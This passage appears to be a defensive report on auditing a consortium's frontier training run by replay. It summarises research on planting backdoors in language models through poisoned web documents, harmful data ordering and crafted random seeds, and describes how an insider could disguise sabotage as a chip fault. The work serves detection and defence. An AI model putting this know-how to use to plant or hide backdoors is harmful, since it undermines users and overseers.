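Suppose each model has a 1% chance of containing a particular backdoor. If the chances are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that both models contain it. But if half of each model's risk comes from a web source that both teams use, that chance rises to about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. If both models have the backdoor, they agree on the wrong answer when the trigger appears.

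Shared libraries create the same problem. Yang and colleagues found a logical bug in cuBLAS, and two teams using the library could both have the resulting errors.

The partners can't settle the question by testing the two models for independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must be extremely reliable. The same problem arises with a trigger that appears in one prompt in ten million, because even a long test may not include a prompt on which both models fail.

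Before paying for a second run, the partners should list everything the two teams would share, including web crawls, libraries, and any language model that writes training examples for both. The second team could use another vendor's chips and libraries, and its own model for writing examples. It will probably still need much of the same web text, so the partners will have to inspect that text directly.

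## Faithful replays of dishonest inputs

A replay checks that the declared inputs produce the recorded weights, but not how anyone chose them. An insider who influences the data, their order, the code, the settings or the random numbers before the trainer commits to the record can therefore alter the model without causing a mismatch. For this reason, Xia and colleagues place harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to outside ReplayAudit's scope, and Donaghy and colleagues claim only that an audit proves Gensyn trained OPEN-1B as declared.

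Researchers have found ways to plant hidden behaviour in a model through the training data, the order of that data and the random numbers used in training, all of which are harder to review than source code.

### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. If it required a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of the data in the consortium's run would be 20 billion tokens, which an insider would struggle to add unnoticed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean data and used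 three seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

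The consortium's run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters but is 77 times larger than the largest of these. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about one token in 48 million. That is a long extrapolation, but even ten times as many documents would contain far fewer tokens than the smallest addition Choi and colleagues detected with their low-compute checks and a replay, about 25 million tokens.

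The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, a model switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

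These behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during pre-training. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

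Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both those open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained each on clean data to act as an agent that works through a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script.

They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a targeted company, which can come up in ordinary work. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

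| Parameters | Company's name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well on ordinary tests as agents trained without poison.

The base models rarely showed the behaviour before post-training because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. A clean test result on the consortium's base checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence about the finished model. The most effective poison was ordinary, harmless-looking technical writing, such as notes on a code change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, it worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for poison written as sample conversations.

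The experiment differs greatly from the consortium's case because its largest model had 1/250 as many parameters as the consortium's and the planted command was a fixed string. A secret loyalty would have to adapt to the situation, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether an attacker could plant adaptive behaviour by the same method. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger dataset. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string.

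*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. Its poison consisted of posts in public web discussions that favoured one named entity over another. At a share of 0.1%, the posts raised a 65-million-parameter base model's rate of preferring the favoured name from 55.3% to 73.9%. After fine-tuning, that model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

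The two studies' results may differ because they tested different kinds of behaviour. Fine-tuning can change a preference that shows up in ordinary answers, but it has little chance to correct a dormant backdoor. However, the studies also differ in model size, data and post-training, and both used models far smaller than frontier models.

### Clean examples in a harmful order

The order of training examples affects the weights even if every example is genuine. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway towards 1, and example B moves it halfway towards −1, so the later example has more influence. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

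*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing the order of training data can reduce a small model's accuracy. Arranging whole batches by their loss reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Redistributing the same images among the batches reduced its best accuracy to between 26% and 31%. Rearranging whole batches changed the accuracy of a small news article classifier by less than one percentage point.

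They also planted backdoors by choosing clean pictures whose combined gradient resembled the gradient of pictures with a trigger. In the best case, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test pictures with the trigger. The rate was about 10% after normal training and 99.7% when the attacker could alter the training pictures. This required access to the model during training, which an insider may have. A different trigger worked at most 34% of the time.

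The backdoor attack also relied on repeating some pictures and leaving out others. An auditor could rule that out by checking that each example appears as often as planned, in an order computed from the seed. OPEN-1B's data stream already allows this check. With such a stream, an insider could influence the order only by changing the files or choosing the seed.

### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

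Picking a favourable seed gives an insider limited control. Suppose again that honest runs differ in their preference for a political party with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Of ten runs, the one that leans furthest in the insider's preferred direction would be about 3 points from the average. Of 100 runs, it would be about 5 points away. Trying ten seeds for the consortium's whole run would cost billions of dollars, though repeating a short stage of post-training would be much cheaper. No realistic number of tries would produce a particular backdoor by luck.

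Someone who can design the random numbers has much more power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for a simple kind of classifier. It makes its decision from the sign of

score = w₁ cos(θ₁) + w₂ cos(θ₂) + …

Each angle θ depends on the input and on random numbers that stay fixed, because training sets only the values w. The attacker draws these numbers with a hidden pattern, so that one small secret change to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. A half turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so the score changes sign and the decision flips.

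The trainer can use honest data and the correct algorithm, and a replay from the recorded random numbers will match. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

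*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that this strong form of undetectability covers only very specific models. These models have one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive if training also changed the random weights, as training a language model does. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the secret can find inputs that fool the cosine classifier at least as well.

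Bogdanov and colleagues built a different backdoor for deeper networks. For any input, the attacker can find a different one that the network treats as nearly the same. The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that no test can reliably distinguish them, however much computing it uses. Their proof requires three conditions:

- The first layer is random, compresses the input and never changes during training.
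- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- Inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Training a large language model normally changes its first layer, which violates the first condition. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) attempts a similar backdoor in modern networks, but its claim that nobody could detect the backdoor is a conjecture. None of these results shows that an insider could backdoor the consortium's model through its random numbers.

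Checking whether the starting weights look random may not be enough. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) relies on a statistical test of this kind, as Proof-of-Learning does, but Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose to stop an attacker. Shavit suggests generating the weights from a short seed with a public random number generator. This is safer because an insider would have to find a seed that happens to produce the pattern they want to hide in the weights, which should be infeasible with a sound generator.

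### Drawing the seed together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together. The third suits a consortium:

1. The members agree on the data, code and settings and publish a hash, D, of all three.
2. Each member picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
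3. Once all the hashes are public, the members reveal their numbers.
4. Everyone computes seed = H(D, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), where r₁ to rₙ are the members' numbers.

If one member picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the third step, the others can't predict the seed. The hashes in the second step prevent the last member from choosing a number based on the others'. Including D, as in Proof-of-Training-Data, stops an insider from tailoring a document to a particular training step.

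A member can still cheat by refusing to reveal their number. The last member to reveal can compute the seed before the others, and if they dislike it, refusing may force a new draw. A public randomness beacon, like the one Xia and colleagues propose for selecting audit steps, removes this option if the partners agree to use one of its future values. They would then have to trust that too few of the beacon's operators are colluding to learn the value early. The partners could also reveal their own numbers before the beacon publishes, then hash them together with its value. A member would then gain nothing by refusing unless they already knew the beacon's value.

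One draw won't be enough for the whole run, because long runs rarely go as planned. If the trainer adds data midway, the partners should commit to the new data and draw again. Retries after a loss spike also need a rule, because otherwise the trainer could choose among them. The software could compute the seed for attempt j as H(seed, j), and the partners could agree in advance to keep the first attempt that completes 1,000 steps without a spike.

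A jointly drawn seed doesn't protect against poisoned data that works in whatever order the model sees it. Hu and colleagues assumed that their poisoned documents would end up at random positions, and the backdoor that Dey and Islam studied worked equally well with all three seeds they used.

### Signatures and filtering logs

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the trainer put the data, their order and the training procedure into a hash tree and sign its root. This makes the trainer responsible for the whole record but doesn't identify who supplied a particular document. The consortium could require every employee or outside supplier to sign the files they add, and anyone who changes a setting to sign the change.

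A signature on a web crawl shows only who downloaded the text. The signer hasn't read it and can't vouch for the people who wrote it. An insider might also steal a colleague's signing key or persuade the colleague to add a file. Requiring another member's signature forces the insider to deceive or recruit one more person.

Insiders can also shape a model by leaving documents out. Someone could remove articles critical of a company, for example, and nothing in the finished token stream would show that they were missing. The record should therefore include the raw collection, the filtering code, the decision on each document, and the name of anyone who made an exception by hand. A second member can then rerun the filter and compare its decisions with those on record.

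Rerunning a data filter exposes unexplained exceptions to its rule, but not a slant in the rule itself. A filter that is supposed to remove badly written pages might give low scores to one party's newspapers, and running it again would give the same scores. Reviewers could look for this by counting what the filter removes from each source, though honest filters also remove more from some sources than from others.

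Publishing the filter also creates a risk. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, warns that attackers might keep adjusting their poison until it passes the filter, and suggests restricting who knows how the filter works. The partners could publish only a hash of the filtering code, let reviewers from two members read the code, and release it to the other members once the data are final, but this still fails if one of those reviewers is the insider.

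### Inspecting the declared data

People can't find a few poisoned documents by reading a sample. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the consortium has 20 billion of them, and a random sample of a million would have about a 1.2% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones.

The partners therefore need software to screen the data. Lamerton and Roger found planted examples this way in a small experiment on secret loyalties. Pre-training is harder because a filter has to catch nearly everything. If it removes 99% of an attacker's documents, the attacker can plant 25,000 so that 250 remain. At the average length Souly and colleagues used, those 25,000 would make up only about 0.0002% of the data.

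False alarms matter less when screening training data than when testing a finished model, because the partners could delete the most suspicious 0.1% of documents without deciding whether anyone had planted them. But this might miss poison written as ordinary technical prose. Searching the data for a suspected trigger can also fail, because a model can learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, as in work by Bouaziz and colleagues that Souly and colleagues describe.

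As a harder case for research, Forethought asks whether an attacker with access to a partly trained model could find innocent-looking text that pushes its weights towards those of a secretly loyal copy. Fixing the data before drawing the seed would make this much harder. Data that the trainer creates during the run lack this protection, and Forethought suggests treating them with extra caution.

Post-training datasets are easier to inspect because they are far smaller. At two minutes each, one person could read 100,000 example answers in about 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years, and a small team could do it in a few months. A reader may still miss a pattern visible only across thousands of examples.

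### Whether replay makes tampering traceable

A supporter of replay could answer, with good reason, that it at least forces an insider to tamper with inputs that other people can inspect and trace to a contributor. Editing the weights of an unrecorded run may leave little evidence, whereas planted documents stay in the record, where investigators can find them years later with better tools.

Tracing works best once someone has discovered the trigger. If the planted documents contain it, a search of the 80-terabyte token stream will find them, and the signatures will lead to whoever added them. When investigators know only the bad behaviour, they can use data attribution, which *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes as estimating how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. Such an estimate may suggest where to look but doesn't prove who was responsible.

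Investigators can also search the saved checkpoints. If the behaviour persists once it appears, bisection takes about 11 tests to find the first of the 2,000 checkpoints that shows it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, however, the behaviour emerged only after post-training, so each test might require fine-tuning the checkpoint first. Finding that checkpoint would also be of little use if the insider's documents were scattered throughout the run.

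The supporter's answer is weakest for text from the open web. An insider could post poisoned text anonymously and wait for the consortium's crawler to collect it. The signature on the crawl would then identify a colleague who did nothing wrong, and the text itself could be traced only to an anonymous account. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia, so the insider wouldn't need to rely on obscure websites.

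If the replay matches on every stretch of training and the partners draw the random seed jointly, an insider can no longer secretly edit the weights or choose what the model sees at a given step. In pre-training, they can then do roughly what an outsider who knows how the filter works could do. Published experiments suggest that this is enough to plant a fixed response, but don't show that it is enough to plant a loyalty that adapts to new situations. In post-training, the insider is much more likely to be identified, because most examples have a known supplier and people can read them.

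The partners should keep the raw data, filtering logs and signatures for as long as anyone uses the model, because someone may discover a trigger long after training ends.

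## What a match or a mismatch proves when the parties distrust each other

When a replay doesn't match the record, the parties know that two computations differed, but not which one went wrong or whether the difference was deliberate. When it does match, they can trust the result only as far as they trust the people and machines that ran the replay. Parties who suspect each other may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

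### Software bugs and gaps in the record

Software faults can make two honest runs differ. Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard to find the point where two training runs that should be identical first diverge. Engineers fix the ordinary sources of variation, such as seeds, kernel choices and the order of sums between machines. The tool then works in three stages:

1. A short trial identifies operations that both runs perform, such as an attention block, even if the two programs arrange the work inside them differently.
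2. During the full runs, a small program computes a 32-bit fingerprint of the numbers going into and out of each operation.
3. OpGuard lines up the two lists of fingerprints and finds the first pair that differ.

Everything before that pair almost certainly agreed, so engineers can look for the fault in that operation or just before it. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days changing settings without finding the cause. With OpGuard, they found it in about 15 minutes. A PyTorch kernel had a seven-year-old timing fault that corrupted a few numbers on one GPU when rare patterns of tokens appeared.

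Zhou and colleagues list 20 production failures at ByteDance that engineers diagnosed with OpGuard. Eighteen came from software or configuration and two from faulty chips. In the 11 cases with reliable logs, diagnosis took between four hours and 14 days by hand and an estimated 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard.

Two of the 20 failures show how an incomplete record could look like tampering. In one, a naming clash reset part of the optimizer's state, so training diverged as soon as it resumed from a checkpoint. An auditor who started from such a checkpoint would get a mismatch at the first step. In the other, two groups of machines had different network layouts, so they added numbers in different orders. If the record had left out the layout, an honest replay could have failed for that reason alone.

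OpGuard also flags harmless differences, typically two to ten when engineers first use it on a new model or type of hardware. Many involve unused padding or temporary storage. Engineers can check each in two or three minutes and write a one-line rule to ignore it. The partners should agree on these rules before training starts, because an insider could propose a rule that hides a real change.

An audit would need a stronger fingerprint than OpGuard's, which combines all the numbers using XOR, an operation on their bits. Different numbers can give the same result. For example, 5 XOR 3 and 4 XOR 2 both equal 6. Random faults rarely leave the fingerprint unchanged, but an insider could make two changes that cancel out. A cryptographic hash prevents this but takes more computation.

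### Chips that silently miscalculate

Engineers call chip errors that go unreported silent data corruption. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, quote three published rates for large training clusters:

- Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, and attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption in GPUs. That is about one every eight days.
- Google saw an event every one to two weeks in clusters of its own TPU chips.
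- ByteDance recorded 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, a category that may include other kinds of fault.

Meta's rate is one event per 3.2 million GPU-hours, which implies about 26 events in the consortium's run. The true number is probably higher, because Meta could count only the errors that someone noticed. The range from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues implies 830 or more.

ByteDance's engineers traced most such incidents to particular GPUs that kept making mistakes. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 of these GPUs. A quarter had shown errors before entering service, and 40% first showed them about a year after. Temperature readings, error counters and memory checks looked normal, and the usual stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Zhou and colleagues separately report 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' checks.

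The errors can depend on the exact operation and numbers, so the best test is to repeat the work that exposed the problem. Even then, the error may not recur. Some defective GPUs failed on every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million. A trainer who correctly blames a chip may therefore be unable to prove it.

The trainer also has to keep the suspect machine available. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that didn't recur on 512 because the faulty machine wasn't among them. Repeating the work on healthy machines exposes the wrong result, but confirming that a defect caused it requires the original machine.

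### How much a result should change the partners' suspicion

Suppose the partners think there is a 1% chance that someone tampered with the run. If someone did, the audit produces a mismatch 96% of the time, roughly the chance of catching 300 scattered alterations by replaying 20 stretches. If nobody did, innocent causes still produce a mismatch 5% of the time. All three figures are invented for illustration.

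Out of 10,000 such runs, 100 involve tampering, and 96 of those produce a mismatch. The other 9,900 are honest, and 495 of those also produce one. So

P(tampering, given a mismatch) = 96 / (96 + 495) ≈ 16%

P(tampering, given a match) = 4 / (4 + 9,405) ≈ 0.04%

A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the explanation is still probably innocent. A match is much more reassuring. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions:

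| Assumption | Suspicion after a mismatch | Suspicion after a match |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16% | 0.04% |
| Investigation explains all but 0.1% of honest runs and never clears a tampered one | 91% | 0.04% |
| The insider altered one step, and the audit covers 1% of the run | 1.2% | 0.99% |
| The insider tampered only with the declared inputs | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, "mismatch" means a mismatch still unexplained after investigation. Identifying innocent causes makes the remaining mismatches far more informative but barely changes how informative a match is. In the last row, honest and tampered runs produce mismatches equally often, so neither a match nor a mismatch should change anyone's mind.

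The 5% may be too low. If unnoticed chip errors were as common as the ones Meta noticed, and occurred independently, an honest audit of 20 stretches would contain at least one mismatch about 41% of the time. A mismatch would then raise suspicion only from 1% to a little over 2%. Errors from a few defective GPUs would cluster and so affect fewer audits.

Partners who distrust each other will start with different estimates of the probability of tampering. In the original example, a partner who starts at 10% should reach 68% after a mismatch, while one who starts at 1% should reach 16%. They can still agree on how strong the evidence is, because a mismatch multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.96/0.05, or about 19, for both of them. Measuring the honest mismatch rate together before the run would settle part of the disagreement in advance.

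### The auditor's own machines and interests

An honest auditor can report a false match, because a trainer and auditor who use the same faulty library may both get the same wrong weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that could help because it checks a single run without comparing it to a second. It infers rules that correct training should obey and flags violations. TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real errors within one training step and found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

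Sharing hardware causes a similar problem. If an auditor uses the trainer's cluster, a GPU that makes the same mistake every time could reproduce the error in the record. Separate machines of the same model avoid this but may share a design flaw or compromised firmware.

The auditor may also want a particular result. Suppose one member state planted the change and the auditor is another member's laboratory that depends on the first state for funding. That laboratory has a reason to report a match. A rival has a reason to report a mismatch, since a false accusation could delay the model or force the trainer to reveal code. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the party under audit may secretly break the rules and that the auditing party may try to steal weights, code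 and data.

The partners should therefore treat the auditor's report as a claim that another member can test. Choosing the auditor by lot also helps, provided the draw excludes members with a direct interest in the result.

### Pairing a trusted device with an untrusted one

A partner may not trust any cluster powerful enough to replay a frontier run, even its own. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the working paper posted on the forum LessWrong, Cankaya proposes splitting the replay between two devices. The "instructor" is small and simple enough for its owner to check thoroughly. The "executor" is an ordinary AI accelerator or cluster that nobody has to trust.

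The proposal uses the example of checking a finished model's internal values. Applied to a stretch of training, it would work like this:

1. The instructor receives the starting checkpoint, the batches, the code and the recorded final hash, and checks that all of them belong to the committed record.
2. It sends the executor everything except the final hash.
3. The executor runs the stretch and returns the resulting state.
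4. The instructor hashes that state and compares it with the record.

An auditor who doesn't see the final hash can't copy it. The same is true of a compromised executor, but only if it has no other connection through which an accomplice could send the hash.

Withholding the answer doesn't help if the executor and the trainer's cluster contain the same hidden fault. A malicious executor can also cause a false mismatch by returning nonsense. Cankaya therefore wants each party to run its own pair of devices, with independently sourced parts and little shared code, and to compare the results.

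*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a different scheme, in which rivals create a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. According to the working paper, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Pairing the devices avoids that problem but is still only a proposal. The instructor would also need to be much more capable to handle a 12-terabyte training state than to compare a few internal values.

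### Agreeing on a procedure before the first mismatch

Cankaya argues that the parties must agree in advance on a series of investigations that will reliably show whether a mismatch came from technical error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. ByteDance already has a useful rule for hardware faults. When two copies of a run give different results, engineers run a third on spare healthy machines and check which one it matches. This assumes that at least one of the original copies is correct and that the copies don't fail in the same way.

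The consortium could build on this by fixing the order of reruns in its contract:

| Result of the reruns | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's second attempt matches the record | A fault in the auditor's first attempt | Test the auditor's machines and close the case |
| The auditor gets the same mismatch again, but a third member matches the record | A persistent fault or false report on the auditor's side | Investigate the auditor |
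| Auditor and third member agree, and the trainer's original machine repeats the recorded error | A defective chip | Replace the chip and correct the run |
| Auditor and third member agree, but the original machine doesn't repeat the error | A rare hardware fault, a missing log entry or tampering | Send the case to an arbitrator |
| Every attempt gives a different result | Nondeterministic software | Find the first differing operation and repair it |

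The contract should name the arbitrator, or a way to choose one, because the partners are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute. It should also set deadlines and require the trainer to isolate the original machine immediately. Otherwise an insider could have it repaired or replaced before anyone tests it.

Disclosure can increase in stages. The partners first exchange hashes until they find the operation where the two runs diverge. The arbitrator then sees only that operation's code, inputs and outputs. If these don't explain the difference, the arbitrator gets the surrounding code, the access logs and permission to question staff. An auditor who raises a false alarm therefore learns little. Cankaya points out that a deliberately triggered fault can still leak one bit of information, and suggests agreeing on a limit for faults.

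Reruns can't show whether someone forgot to log a change or deliberately hid it, so a finding of malice would need evidence of what people did, such as a deleted log, a stolen password or messages planning the change. The procedure should therefore allow a verdict of "unexplained" and state what happens to the model in that case.

### Hiding among false alarms

A saboteur could disguise a change as a chip error by altering the output of one operation on one machine. When the error doesn't recur, the trainer can point out that some defective GPUs almost never repeat their errors. The size of the change may not distinguish sabotage from a fault either, because errors from one defective GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested were below 0.001, while others were far larger. Cankaya recognises that excuses weaken deterrence if the partners accept them too easily, but that an agreement would soon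 collapse if every bug counted as a violation.

One reply is to limit how many unexplained mismatches the partners will tolerate. Suppose tests before the run suggest that an honest audit will leave two unexplained mismatches on average, and the partners agree to investigate fully if there are six or more. An honest audit would reach six by chance about 1.7% of the time. An insider whose changes added ten mismatches would always trigger an investigation, but one who added a single mismatch would trigger it only about 5% of the time. The limit therefore deters repeated interference much better than a single well-placed edit.

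The partners could also try to limit how much harm an unexplained difference can do. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes this approach to AI outputs. It measures how well an honest computation predicts each output token, since a cheat can hide information only in what remains unpredictable. A similar limit for training would be harder to set, because a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights.

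The best response to a single edit is to undo every confirmed mismatch in the trainer's record, whatever its cause. If two members agree on the state after step 120,050 and the record differs, the trainer resumes from their state and discards everything it computed after that step. This removes the edit even if the saboteur escapes blame. It also protects the model from a real chip error, so the partners can act without accusing anyone.

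Undoing a change is much cheaper if the audit keeps pace with training. If the auditor finds the mismatch a day later, the trainer loses about 2,000 steps, worth $3.8 million at Nebius's price. If nobody finds it until training ends, repeating the remaining 80,000 steps takes 40 days and costs about $150 million. The partners will then be under much more pressure to accept a chip error as the explanation.
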